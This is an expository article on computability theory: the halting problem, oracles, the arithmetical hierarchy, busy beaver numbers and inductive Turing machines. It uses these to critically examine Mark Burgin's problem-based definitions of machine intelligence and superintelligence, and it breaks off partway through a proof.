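# Machine intelligence defined as problem-solving power, and what the limits of Turing machines mean for superintelligence

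## Problems, Turing machines and the halting problem

Mark Burgin and Jiří Wiedermann, two theorists of computation, try to explain what makes one machine more intelligent than another by comparing the problems each can solve. A machine ranks higher than another if it can solve every problem the other can and at least one more. Superintelligence might then be a place in this ranking. The ranking comes from computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic that dates from the 1930s and studies what step-by-step methods can and cannot calculate.

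The better-known definitions of superintelligence are informal and use humans as the standard. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

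Neither definition specifies how much counts as "far" or "much", or how to compare two machines that both outperform every person. They also leave it unclear whether the superior machine does things that people could never do, or does the same things faster and with fewer mistakes. Computability theory has exact tools for drawing this distinction.

### Problems and the machines that decide them

In computability theory, a problem is an infinite set of questions of the same form, called its instances. For example, "Given any whole number, is it prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one of its instances. A method solves a problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance, so one wrong answer disqualifies it, even after a trillion right ones. The method can take any amount of time on an instance, even longer than the age of the universe, as long as it eventually finishes.

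Alan Turing gave the word "method" an exact meaning in 1936. A Turing machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it, has an endless tape of squares with one symbol on each, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a finite table. For each pair of a state and a symbol, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction in which to move the head by one square, and the next state. Formally the table is a function

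δ: Q × A → A × {L, R} × Q,

where Q is the set of states and A the set of symbols. The machine starts with its input on the tape. If it ever enters a special halting state it stops, and the contents of the tape are the result. A run that never stops has no result.

A Turing machine can test whether a number is even using only two working states, E and O. The input is a row of 1s whose length is the number, and the machine starts in state E on the leftmost 1. Whenever it reads a 1, it erases the 1, moves right and switches to the other state. When it reaches a blank, it writes a 1 if it is in state E, then halts. The tape ends up with a single 1 if the number is even and empty if it is odd.

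Every program is a finite table, so we can write it as a string of letters and convert the string into a number, its code. Turing used such codes to construct a universal machine, which takes the code of any machine together with an input and simulates that machine's run. One region of its tape holds the coded table, and another records the simulated machine's tape, head position and state. To simulate each step, it finds the rule in the table that matches the current state and symbol, then writes out the next configuration. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite. Machines with several tapes, a two-dimensional tape, or the ability to follow many branches at once compute exactly the same functions as the plain model, so they can't solve any additional problems.

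A machine *decides* a problem if it halts on every instance with the correct "yes" or "no". A weaker requirement is that it *confirms* the "yes" cases: it halts with "yes" whenever that is the right answer, and otherwise either prints "no" or runs forever. For example, a universal machine can confirm that a given program halts on a given input by simulating the program and printing "yes" if the simulation stops. If the program does not halt, the simulation runs forever, and an observer watching it can never tell whether it will eventually stop.

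The Church-Turing thesis connects facts about Turing machines to methods in general. Named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, it states that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective procedure can. Ord's *Hypercomputation* explains Turing's idea of an effective procedure as one that an infinitely patient mathematician could carry out with unlimited paper and pencils and no insight. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective procedure" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is good. Church's lambda calculus and the theory of recursive functions had different starting points but define the same class of functions as Turing machines, and in ninety years nobody has produced a convincing counterexample.

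Tamburrini (1998) writes in *Turing machines* that the Church-Turing thesis leads people to interpret results about Turing machines as "absolute limitations of computing agents". Ord objects that this interpretation goes further than the thesis, because Turing analysed a methodical human calculator. Whether some physical process could do more is a question for physics that no theorem about Turing machines settles. Ord is right about the logic, but he offers only theoretical models that exceed the limit, and no working device.

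### No Turing machine solves the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops on that input. No Turing machine can solve it, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose that there is a machine H which, given the code p of any program and any input x, always stops, and which prints "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to build a second machine, D. Given a code p, D first runs H on the pair (p, p), which determines whether program p halts when its input is its own code.
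3. If H prints "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "no", D halts.
4. D is a Turing machine, since it consists of H and a few extra rules. It therefore has a code of its own, d.
5. Run D on d. If D halts, then H printed "no" for the pair (d, d), so by step 1 D does not halt on d. If D does not halt, then H (which always stops) printed "yes", so by step 1 D does halt on d.
6. Both cases are contradictory. Copying a code and looping are easy to program, which leaves only the supposition in step 1 to give up. H does not exist.

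The proof depends on the assumption in its first step that H always stops. If the universal machine replaces H, the contradiction disappears, because D, run on d, simulates D running on d, and so on without end, so D never halts and never gives an answer. For the same reason, the proof doesn't apply to machines that may print a provisional answer and never have to stop. The theorem also shows that no machine can confirm every case in which a program runs for ever. If one could, we could run it alongside the simulator. One of the two would have to stop, so together they would decide the halting problem.

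Turing's own theorem came before the halting version and was slightly different. His machines printed the digits of real numbers, so a well-behaved machine never halted, and the problem he first proved unsolvable was whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. He then used this result to prove that his real target, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, was unsolvable too. This is the problem of finding a method to tell whether any given statement of first-order logic is derivable.

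The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not identify any particular program whose behaviour is impossible to find out. For one program on one input, either a machine that always prints "yes" or a machine that always prints "no" gives the right answer. For a finite list of programs, a table of answers does the same job. The difficulty is knowing which table is right, and mathematicians can often find that out with an argument tailored to the programs in question. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, did this for a machine with only five states that no one had managed to classify. Xu restated the machine's behaviour as a set of rules acting on a list of whole numbers, and proved that the machine never halts.

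### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 1939 Turing imagined giving a machine an oracle, a device that answers questions about one fixed problem that the machine cannot solve itself. In Ord's description, the machine encodes a number on its tape and enters a special "call" state. It then moves to one state if the number belongs to the oracle's set and to another if it does not. The machine otherwise works like an ordinary Turing machine.

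A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide that problem with one call. It can also decide every problem whose "yes" cases an ordinary machine can confirm, because it can use the oracle to determine whether the confirming machine would ever stop. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would take a single query about a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not such a sum and stops when it finds one. If the program never halts, the conjecture is true.

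Such a machine still has a halting problem, because its programs may call the oracle, and the oracle only covers programs without such calls. If a machine with the halting oracle, H*, could decide whether any program *with* oracle calls halts, we could build D* from it as in steps 2 and 3 above. D* is itself a program with oracle calls, so it has a code, and running it on that code yields the same contradiction. H* therefore cannot exist. A stronger oracle can solve the halting problem for programs that call the first oracle, but not for programs that call the stronger oracle itself, and this continues without end. No choice of oracle can end the sequence, because there are more sets of whole numbers than there are programs. Ord points out that every function on the whole numbers is computable with some oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable.

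The logician Stephen Kleene instead classified problems by the form of their shortest statement, and arrived at a matching set of levels. A machine can always check whether program p halts on input x within t steps, by running p for t steps. The halting problem adds one quantifier to this test: *there is* a t such that p halts on x within t steps. Problems of this form make up the level Σ1. The opposite question, whether p runs forever on x, belongs to the level Π1, whose form is *for all*: *for all* t, p has not halted on x within t steps. Asking whether p halts on every input takes two quantifiers, *for all* x *there is* a t such that p halts on x within t steps, and problems of this form make up the level Π2.

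| Level | Form | Example | Does a machine with the halting oracle decide every problem at this level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is a t … | the program halts on this input | yes |
| Π1 | for all t … | the program never halts on this input | yes |
| Π2 | for all x there is a t … | the program halts on every input | no |

In general, a problem is in Σn if we can state it as n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", followed by a computable test. It is in Πn if the first quantifier is "for all", and in Δn if we can state it both ways. These classes form the arithmetical hierarchy. Turing's original question, whether a machine prints digits forever, is also in Π2, because we can state it as "for every number k, there is a time by which the machine has printed k digits".

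The rankings by quantifiers and by oracles correspond exactly. Δ1 contains the problems that ordinary Turing machines can decide, Δ2 those that machines with the halting oracle can decide, Δ3 those that machines with the next oracle up can decide, and so on. Σ2 contains the problems whose "yes" cases a machine with the halting oracle can confirm, including the halting problem for such machines.

This correspondence explains why the last row of the table has a "no". For any question of the form "for all x there is a t such that R(x, t)", where R is a computable test, there is a program that takes x as input and tries t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until R(x, t) holds. The program halts on every input exactly when the answer is "yes". A machine that could decide "halts on every input" could therefore decide every Π2 question. One such question is whether a program that can call the halting oracle runs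 forever, and no machine with that oracle can decide it.

The hierarchy has infinitely many levels, each containing problems that the levels below do not, but it still leaves out most problems. It includes only those that can be defined in the language of arithmetic, which are countable, while the sets of whole numbers are uncountable.

### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a sequence of numbers, the busy beaver function. It is defined using all Turing machines with n working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run for ever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that halts. There are only finitely many machines for each n, so S(n) is a definite finite number. Radó also introduced a variant that counts the 1s left on the tape.

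| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

If a machine could compute S(n) for every n, it could solve the halting problem. Given a program with n states, it would run the program for S(n) steps, and if the program had not halted by then, it never would. This method assumes the program starts on an empty tape, but it also covers programs that take input, because additional states can write the input first. An upper bound on S(n) would work as well as the exact value, so no computable function can exceed S(n) for every n.

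S eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. Let f be computable and never decreasing, and let c be a number of states sufficient to double a row of 1s, compute f of the new length, and write that many 1s. For any n of at least 2c, there is a machine with n states that uses n − c of them to write n − c 1s and the remaining c to carry out this procedure. Doubling gives 2(n − c) 1s, which is at least n, so the machine writes at least f(n) 1s and then halts. Writing these 1s alone takes at least f(n) steps, so S(n) is greater than f(n) for every n from 2c onwards.

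S(n) can still be found for particular values of n, though experts have often doubted it. Radó thought the case of four states "entirely hopeless" in 1963. Allen Brady settled it twenty years later, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had by then found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had yet shown that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs for ever.

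The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers, began working on this in 2022. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) wrote up the result in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing has accepted the paper.

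A five-state table has ten entries, and each entry has 21 possibilities (two symbols, two directions and five next states, or else a halt). That makes 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion machines. Discarding duplicates and irrelevant variations reduces this to 181,385,789. The proof then passes each machine through a series of *deciders*, programs that each determine whether the machines in one large family halt. Most of them prove that a machine runs for ever by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and always leads from one member to another. No list of deciders can work for all machines of all sizes, and even with five states, thirteen machines needed individual proofs. The proof for one of these, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq. Another, Skelet #1, eventually falls into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5.41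 × 10⁵¹ steps.

Only lower bounds are known for six states, and they are too large for ordinary notation. The expression 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one before, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. By 2022 researchers knew that S(6) is greater than 10↑↑15. Quanta Magazine (2025) remarked that putting a digit on every atom in the universe would make no measurable progress in writing out such a number. In June 2025 mxdys raised the bound to more than 10↑↑11,010,000, and broke the record again nine days later. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, the newer record, which still stands, is that S(6) is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1. Here each tower's height is the value of the expression to its right, and a fractional height interpolates between towers of whole-number height.

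On 30 October 2026 the wiki listed 608 six-state machines, up to equivalence, that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever. Some may stay on the list for a long time. Determining S(6) requires settling whether one of them, Antihydra, halts. That depends on a relative of the Collatz conjecture, an old, unsolved question about what happens when a simple arithmetical rule is applied to a number repeatedly.

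With more states, the obstacles become logical. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would require settling the conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms are not enough to prove this, or to prove the value of S(748). Other researchers claim to have reduced the number of states to 432, though Blanchard and colleagues list that result as still awaiting verification. A mathematician who accepts stronger axioms, such as the old ones plus the assumption that they are consistent, can immediately prove that this machine never halts. The same limit then applies to a machine that searches the stronger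 axioms for a contradiction.

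## Intelligence as the set of problems a system can solve

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, and we can use the same ranking to grade the machines that solve them. In *Algorithmic Problem Complexity* (2008), Burgin graded problems by the class of machine needed to solve them. In *Problem-Oriented Foundations of Intelligence in the Context of Superintelligence* (2020), he instead started from a set of problems and defined intelligent systems as those that can solve them. The 2020 work is a short conference paper that consists mostly of definitions and propositions, without proofs, so its claims need checking. One of its central claims is false as stated.

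### Traits, tasks and problems

Psychologists have proposed separate measures of analytical, creative, social, practical and emotional intelligence, but have no standard definition of intelligence itself. Burgin sorts the existing models into three kinds. In an *attributive* model, a person is intelligent if they have certain traits, such as the ability to reason logically or to plan. In a *behavioural* model, they are intelligent if they can perform certain tasks. In an *enigmatic* model, they are intelligent if they can solve certain problems. Burgin's own theory also defines intelligence by the problems a system can solve.

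Burgin claims that we can convert any task-based model into a problem-based one and vice versa, and that we can regard either as trait-based. The second claim is easy to accept, since being able to solve certain problems is itself a trait. Converting tasks to problems works when a task has one exact output. For example, multiplying two numbers becomes the problem "Is the k-th digit of x times y equal to d?", and a machine that can answer every such question can build the product digit by digit. But the task of calming a frightened child doesn't correspond to any list of questions with exact answers, and he does not explain how he would convert it.

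Burgin also thinks that intelligence depends on a person's surroundings. Someone who is intelligent in the jungle, he writes, "can be dumb in a big contemporary city". He accounts for this with the *intelligence parameter* P, the set of problems we judge a system by, which changes when we move from the jungle to the city.

### Burgin's definitions

The theory compares two classes of systems, H and K. If S(X) stands for the set of problems that a system X can solve, Burgin's three conditions are:

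- Condition A: for every system T in K, there is a system X in H that can solve everything T can, so that S(T) ⊆ S(X).
- Condition B: every system X in H can solve every problem in P, so that P ⊆ S(X).
- Condition C: for every problem in P, there is a system in H that can solve it.

The table below helps to tell these apart by showing which of four problems each of three systems solves. The computer is universal and has unlimited memory, and someone gives it the right program for each problem if one exists.

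| | Is this number even? | Is this number prime? | Do the brackets in this text match? | Does this program halt on this input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number tester | yes | yes | no | no |
| Text checker | yes | no | yes | no |
| Computer | yes | yes | yes | no |

Let P consist of primality and bracket matching. The number tester solves the first problem and the text checker solves the second, so together they satisfy Condition C. They do not satisfy Condition B, because neither system solves both problems.

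Burgin defines the rest of his vocabulary from Conditions A and B.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H is complete for K | Condition A holds | The number tester and the computer, as a pair, are complete for the class of all three systems, because the computer can match each of them |
| H is complete in K | Condition A holds, and every system in H is also in K | The same pair, since both systems are among the three |
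| X is total for K | X satisfies Condition A on its own | The computer is total for the class of the number tester and the text checker |
| X is universal in K | X is total for K and belongs to K | The computer is universal in the class of all three |
| H is weakly intelligent with respect to P | Condition B holds | The number tester alone, if P is evenness and primality |
| H is robustly intelligent for K with respect to P | Conditions A and B both hold | The number tester and the computer, with the same P and with all three systems as K |

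Completeness depends on the best systems in a class. In Burgin's example, a class of Turing machines is complete in the class of all Turing machines if it contains at least one universal machine, however little the others can do. Weak intelligence depends on the worst system in the class, because Condition B does not hold if any member fails on even one problem in P.

### Systems that the ranking cannot compare

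In the table of systems and problems, the computer ranks above both the number tester and the text checker, because it solves everything each of them solves and more. The number tester and the text checker are incomparable, because each solves a problem the other does not. They are not equal, since equal systems solve the same problems.

As the number of problems grows, most pairs of sets of solved problems become incomparable, meaning that neither set contains the other. Four problems allow 16 different sets, which form 120 pairs. One set contains the other in 65 of these pairs, and neither does in 55. With 20 problems, one set contains the other in fewer than 1% of pairs. Real systems do not solve random selections of problems, so more of them are probably comparable than these figures suggest, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Unsolvable problems can't all be ranked in a single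 order either. Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved in 1954 that there are two unsolvable problems, both decidable with the halting oracle, where an oracle for either one does not let a machine solve the other.

We could rank all systems on a single scale by giving points for each problem. If each problem is worth one point, the number tester and the text checker tie, but the number tester wins if primality is worth two, and the text checker wins if bracket matching is worth two. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every scoring system of this kind is arbitrary, because for any model that yields a precise score, another that is about equally plausible yields a very different one. Samuel Alexander, who proposed a measure of intelligence for idealised agents whose knowledge a Turing machine can list, anticipated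 the related objection that such agents may not be ranked in a single order. Burgin's approach avoids the objection to scoring because it needs no weights, but it doesn't determine which of two specialists is more intelligent.

The choice of P makes the definition arbitrary again. If P contains only evenness, all three systems in the table count as intelligent. Adding primality to P excludes the text checker, and adding bracket matching instead excludes the number tester. If P includes the halting problem, none of them qualifies. Enlarging P can only remove systems. This is Burgin's Proposition 6, which states that a class that is weakly intelligent with respect to P remains so with respect to any part of P.

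Burgin suggests that his approach could reorganise the types of intelligence that psychologists distinguish. Presumably emotional intelligence would be the ability to solve one set of problems and practical intelligence the ability to solve another. But he doesn't list the problems in either set, and people who disagree about what emotional intelligence is would probably disagree about its list too.

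Burgin also allows a class of machines to determine P, which avoids choosing problems one by one. "Intelligent" then means "at least as powerful as those machines". This works best for classes that computer scientists have already ranked by power. Burgin's *Axiomatic Theory of Algorithms* gives the standard example. Finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory, are the weakest. Pushdown automata add a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible, so they can keep track of open brackets to any depth. Turing machines are stronger still. A pushdown automaton with *two* stacks is as powerful as a Turing machine, because one stack can hold the tape to the left of the head and the other the tape to the right.

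Even here the ranking depends on what counts as solving. Burgin distinguishes between *deciding* a set and *accepting* it, which means confirming its members. Turing machines can accept the set of programs that halt, so they would solve the halting problem if accepting counted as solving. The 2020 definitions do not specify which of these "solve" means. Only deciding fits the usual meaning of solving a problem, and in that sense Turing machines cannot solve the halting problem.

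### Is a complete class an intelligent one?

By Burgin's Proposition 5, H is complete for K if and only if H is weakly intelligent with respect to K_P, the set of problems that at least one system in K can solve.

Weak intelligence implies completeness if H has at least one member. Let X be a system in H, and T any system in K. Everything T can solve is in K_P by definition, and X can solve everything in K_P, so X can solve everything T can, which is Condition A.

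The converse is false. Every class is complete in itself, as Burgin's Lemma 2 states, because each system can match itself. Let H and K both be the class containing the number tester and the text checker. K_P then contains evenness, primality and bracket matching, and neither system solves all three, so the class is complete without being weakly intelligent. If H and K are instead the class of all Turing machines, K_P is the set of all decidable problems, but the class includes machines that loop forever on every input and solve nothing. For the proposition to hold, each of those machines would have to solve every decidable problem.

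Completeness implies only Condition C. Each problem in K_P is solved by some system in K, and if H is complete for K, H contains a system that can do everything that system can. Condition C does not imply completeness. The number tester and the text checker between them solve every problem in the table that the computer solves, but neither can do everything the computer can.

When H has only one member, "every system in H" and "some system in H" mean the same thing, and the three conditions are equivalent for P = K_P. Proposition 5 is therefore true of a single system X, which is total for K exactly when it can solve every problem in K_P. This is enough to compare individual machines with a class.

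Burgin also adds a clause to K_P that might make the full proposition true. He requires that systems in H "can do necessary reductions of problems", but does not define a reduction. In computability theory, a reduction from problem Q to problem R is a computable function f that translates each question x of Q into a question f(x) of R with the same answer.

The definition needs some interpretation before it can be applied to Turing machines. Under a literal reading, a Turing machine decides at most one problem, because it has one fixed table. A universal machine decides none, because it runs forever whenever the program it simulates does. It can tell whether a number is even only if its input also includes the code of a program that tests for evenness. Burgin counts the universal Turing machine as universal in his sense, so he must allow us to put a fixed program in front of every question.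 Proposition 5 still fails under this *prefix rule*, because a machine that loops on every input still loops when the input includes a program.

A looser rule would let someone outside the system apply any computable translation. But then a machine that only tests for evenness would count as solving every decidable problem. The outsider would solve each question and translate it into 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", and the machine would only report whether that number is even. Even this rule would not help the looping machine, so Proposition 5 would still be false.

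The clause makes the proposition true only if it means that every system in H can, by itself, turn any problem in K_P into one it can solve. The class of all Turing machines would then not satisfy the clause, so it would no longer be a counterexample. But this reading assumes that every system in H can solve everything in K_P, which was supposed to follow from completeness.

Translations can also make the ranking contradict itself. In *Comparing Computational Power*, Boker and Dershowitz (2005) consider functions that leave odd numbers unchanged, and that treat an even number by halving it, applying some computable function and doubling the result. These are only some of the computable functions, so ranking by inclusion puts them lower. Yet if we represent each number n by 2n, they can simulate every computable function. Someone who switches between inclusion and simulation can therefore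 prove that a class is stronger than itself. Boker and Dershowitz propose that class M is stronger than class N only if M can simulate N under some encoding and N cannot simulate M under any.

By this test, Turing machines cannot simulate any larger class that contains all the computable functions. Suppose they could. The larger class would include the function "add 1", so some Turing machine would turn the encoding of n into the encoding of n + 1. By starting from the encoding of 0 and repeating this step, a Turing machine could encode any number. Turing machines could then compute every function in the larger class by encoding the input, running the simulation and decoding the result, so the class would not be larger.

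This proof assumes the same encoding for inputs and outputs. With yes-or-no problems we encode only the questions, so the encoding can contain the answers. Boker and Dershowitz describe an encoding that doubles a program's number and adds 1 if the program fails to halt on some input. A machine could then solve an unsolvable problem by checking whether the encoded number is odd. So Burgin's reductions must at least be computable, and the prefix rule is the safer choice.

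### Turing intelligence and superintelligence

*Turing intelligence* here means the level of a system that can solve exactly the problems Turing machines can solve. Burgin's 2020 paper does not define this term. Such a system is therefore total for the class of all Turing machines, and the set of problems it can solve is Δ1 in the arithmetical hierarchy.

A universal Turing machine has Turing intelligence under the prefix rule. Some classes of machines, such as finite automata, have no universal member. After reading a prefix, a finite automaton with n states is in one of those states, and that state alone determines how it treats the question that follows. It can therefore imitate at most n different automata, although there are infinitely many. A real computer with fixed memory is strictly a very large finite automaton, so it falls short of Turing intelligence. It reaches this level only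 if we assume that we can always add more memory.

The level does not depend on speed, or on whether anyone has written the programs the machine would need. Two universal machines are at the same level even if one takes a century to do what the other does in a second.

The prefix rule can also give a high rank to a machine that looks like a specialist. One example is a box that only answers halting questions. To find out whether 91 is prime, we can write a program that halts if its input is prime and loops forever otherwise, then ask the box whether that program halts on 91. The same method works for every decidable problem, so the box can solve everything that Turing machines can, as well as the halting problem.

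The problems Burgin graded in *Algorithmic Problem Complexity* include halting, totality (whether a Turing machine gives a result for every input), emptiness (whether it gives a result for no input) and infinity (whether it gives a result for infinitely many inputs). A system with Turing intelligence can solve none of these four. A machine with the halting oracle can solve halting and emptiness, but not totality or infinity. It can solve emptiness because it can use the oracle to check whether a program that tries all inputs in parallel and stops at the first result ever halts. Inductive Turing machines of the first order, which take the same steps as ordinary ones but never have to halt, also compute more than Turing machines, according to *From the Closed Classical Algorithmic Universe to an Open World* (2012).

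Burgin does not define superintelligence in his formal theory. The word appears in the title, introduction and conclusion of *Problem-Oriented Foundations of Intelligence in the Context of Superintelligence*, but not in any of its numbered definitions. For the concept, Burgin cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and his own 2017 article "Swarm Superintelligence and Actor Systems".

His other definitions suggest a natural reconstruction, though it is not his own. A system X is superintelligent relative to a class K if it can solve every problem that any system in K can solve and at least one that none of them can, or in symbols, K_P ⊊ S(X). If only the four problems in the table count, the computer is superintelligent relative to the class containing only the number tester. It is not superintelligent relative to the class containing both the number tester and the text checker, even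 though it ranks above each of them, because at least one of them solves every problem it solves.

If K is the class of all Turing machines, no ordinary computer can be superintelligent, however fast, but a machine with the halting oracle is. If K is the class of machines with the halting oracle, a superintelligent system would need something stronger, and the same is true at every higher level of the hierarchy. The reconstruction therefore gives "superintelligent" an exact meaning only once we choose K.

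The reconstruction is also stricter than Bostrom's informal definition, which requires superiority only in *practically* every field. A system that fails on one problem that some member of K can solve is not superintelligent under the reconstruction, even if it solves a thousand problems that no member can solve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have superhuman ability in some domains and surprising failures in others, and they argue that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. In Burgin's ranking, a system like that would often be incomparable with people, neither above nor below them.

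## Inductive Turing machines and what they can solve

Inductive Turing machines of the first order differ from ordinary Turing machines only in what counts as the result. An ordinary machine must halt to give a result, whereas an inductive machine's result is its output once that output stops changing.

### How an inductive machine settles the halting problem

In *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, Burgin describes the simplest inductive Turing machine as having three tapes, for input, working and output. If the machine halts, the word on the output tape is the result. If it runs forever but the word stays the same from some step onwards, that word is the result. If the word keeps changing, there is no result. Burgin took the name from induction, where we check a statement case by case through an unlimited sequence of cases.

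Under this rule, a very short program deals with the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, the machine

1. prints "does not halt" on the output tape,
2. simulates p on x, step by step, on the working tape, and
3. overwrites the output with "halts" if the simulation stops.

If p halts on x, the output changes once, from "does not halt" to "halts", and stays there. If p runs forever, the output stays at "does not halt" from the beginning. An inductive machine *settles* a problem if its output eventually stays at the right answer on every instance. This machine therefore settles the halting problem, which no Turing machine can decide.

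A good test is a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts only if it finds one. An observer watches the output tape and the progress of the simulation while the program runs.

| Moment | Word on the output tape | What the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the simulation starts | does not halt | Nothing, because the machine starts this way for every program |
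| After the program has tested 100 | does not halt | The conjecture holds up to 100 |
| After it has tested 4 × 10¹⁸ | does not halt | The conjecture holds up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which mathematicians have already checked by computer |
| When the program stops, if it ever does | halts | The conjecture is false, and the answer is final |

If the conjecture is true, the last row never happens. The right answer is then on the tape before the simulation takes its first step, but the observer can watch for a billion years without learning that it is right. The tapes would look the same if the smallest counterexample had a thousand digits and the program had not reached it yet. A mathematician who proved the conjecture would know that the word on the tape is final, but that knowledge would come from the proof.

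The observer therefore learns no more than from a universal machine simulating the same program. The only difference is that the inductive machine has an answer written on its tape while the simulation runs, and that answer is correct if the program never stops.

### Finitely many steps, but no way to compute how many

For every program and input, the final answer arrives after finitely many steps, because the output changes at most once.

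No computable function gives an upper limit, for all programs, on the number of steps the inductive machine takes to reach its final answer. If one did, an ordinary Turing machine could run the inductive machine for that many steps, read the answer and halt. It would then decide the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Among programs with n states that start on an empty tape, the last correction comes after S(n) simulated steps. S(n) is the busy beaver value, the largest number of steps any of these programs takes before halting, and it grows faster than every computable function.

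### Gold, Putnam and the level Δ2

Burgin introduced inductive Turing machines in 1983. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam had described the same kind of computation in 1965, in two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Burgin developed his machines independently but credits Gold and Putnam with the first algorithms of this kind.

Gold and Putnam worked with sequences of guesses. A problem P is *limit computable* if there is a computable function f(x, t), the guess about x at time t, such that

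- if the answer to P for x is "yes", then f(x, t) = 1 from some time onwards, and
- if the answer is "no", then f(x, t) = 0 from some time onwards.

For the halting problem, f is 1 if the program has halted within t steps and 0 otherwise. An inductive machine can solve any limit computable problem by computing each guess in turn and rewriting its output whenever the guess changes. Conversely, the word on an inductive machine's output tape after t steps is a computable guess, so the two definitions cover the same problems.

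These problems make up the level Δ2. One half of the proof follows directly from the definition. The answer for x is "yes" exactly when there is a time s such that f(x, t) = 1 for all t ≥ s, which is a Σ2 statement. Because the guesses eventually settle, the answer is also "yes" exactly when, for every s, there is a later t with f(x, t) = 1, which is a Π2 statement. A problem that can be written in both forms is in Δ2.

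The other half uses the fact that a machine with the halting oracle can decide every problem in Δ2. An inductive machine has no oracle, but it can imitate one by guessing. At stage t it runs the oracle machine's program for t steps. Whenever the program queries the oracle about whether a computation halts, the inductive machine supplies "yes" if that computation has halted within t steps and "no" otherwise. It then prints whatever result this run gives. Some early answers will be wrong, but the run with the real oracle makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage onwards all the answers it needs are right and the printed result never changes.

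Inductive Turing machines and machines with the halting oracle solve the same problems, but only the oracle machine's user knows when the answer is final. The oracle machine can use the oracle to check whether an inductive machine's output will ever change after step t. It tries t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the oracle's answer is "no", then reads the inductive machine's output at that step and halts. The rank Δ2 does not distinguish between getting an answer with this assurance and getting one without it.

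Putnam also considered procedures that may change their guess at most k times, for some fixed k. The halting problem needs one change. The question "Does p halt while q runs for ever?" needs two, because the machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" if p halts first, and returns to "no" if q halts as well. Putnam proved that these procedures settle exactly the problems built from Σ1 problems with "and", "or" and "not".

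*Early Hypercomputers*, a chapter on such machines, places the functions that simple inductive machines compute in Σ3 ∩ Π3, a larger class than Δ2. The larger class allows for machines that give a result on some inputs but not on others. The inputs on which an inductive machine gives a result can form any set in Σ2, including sets outside Δ2. To solve a problem, a machine must give a result on every input, and the problems that simple inductive machines can solve are exactly those in Δ2.

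Gold was interested in learning, where the definition is hard to do without. Suppose a learner sees the values of an unknown polynomial at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and always guesses the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the values so far. If the true polynomial has degree d, the guess is right after d + 1 values and never changes again. But the learner doesn't know d, so it can never be sure that the next value will fit its guess. A procedure that had to stop and give a final answer couldn't guarantee that the answer was right either, because infinitely many polynomials fit any finite list of values. Machine learning researchers still study this kind of success in the limit, under the name "inductive inference".

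### A problem that first-order machines cannot settle

First-order inductive machines cannot decide whether a program halts on every input. Suppose a machine runs the program on input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, printing "no" at the start of each run and "yes" when the run stops. If the program runs for ever on some input, the output stays at "no", which is correct. If it halts on every input, the output alternates between "no" and "yes" for ever, so the machine gives no result. Printing "yes" at the outset doesn't help either, because the machine would have to change it to "no" if a run never stopped, and no finite amount of simulation shows that a run will never stop.

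No cleverer method exists, because the problem is in Π2 but not in Δ2. A direct proof follows the pattern of the proof for ordinary machines, but it starts with the question of whether an inductive machine's output ever settles.

1. Suppose that an inductive machine H settles this question for every inductive machine and every input.
2. Build a machine D that takes a machine's code m, runs H on the pair (m, m), and looks at H's output after each step. While that output is "settles", D keeps switching its own output between 0 and 1. Otherwise D leaves its output alone.
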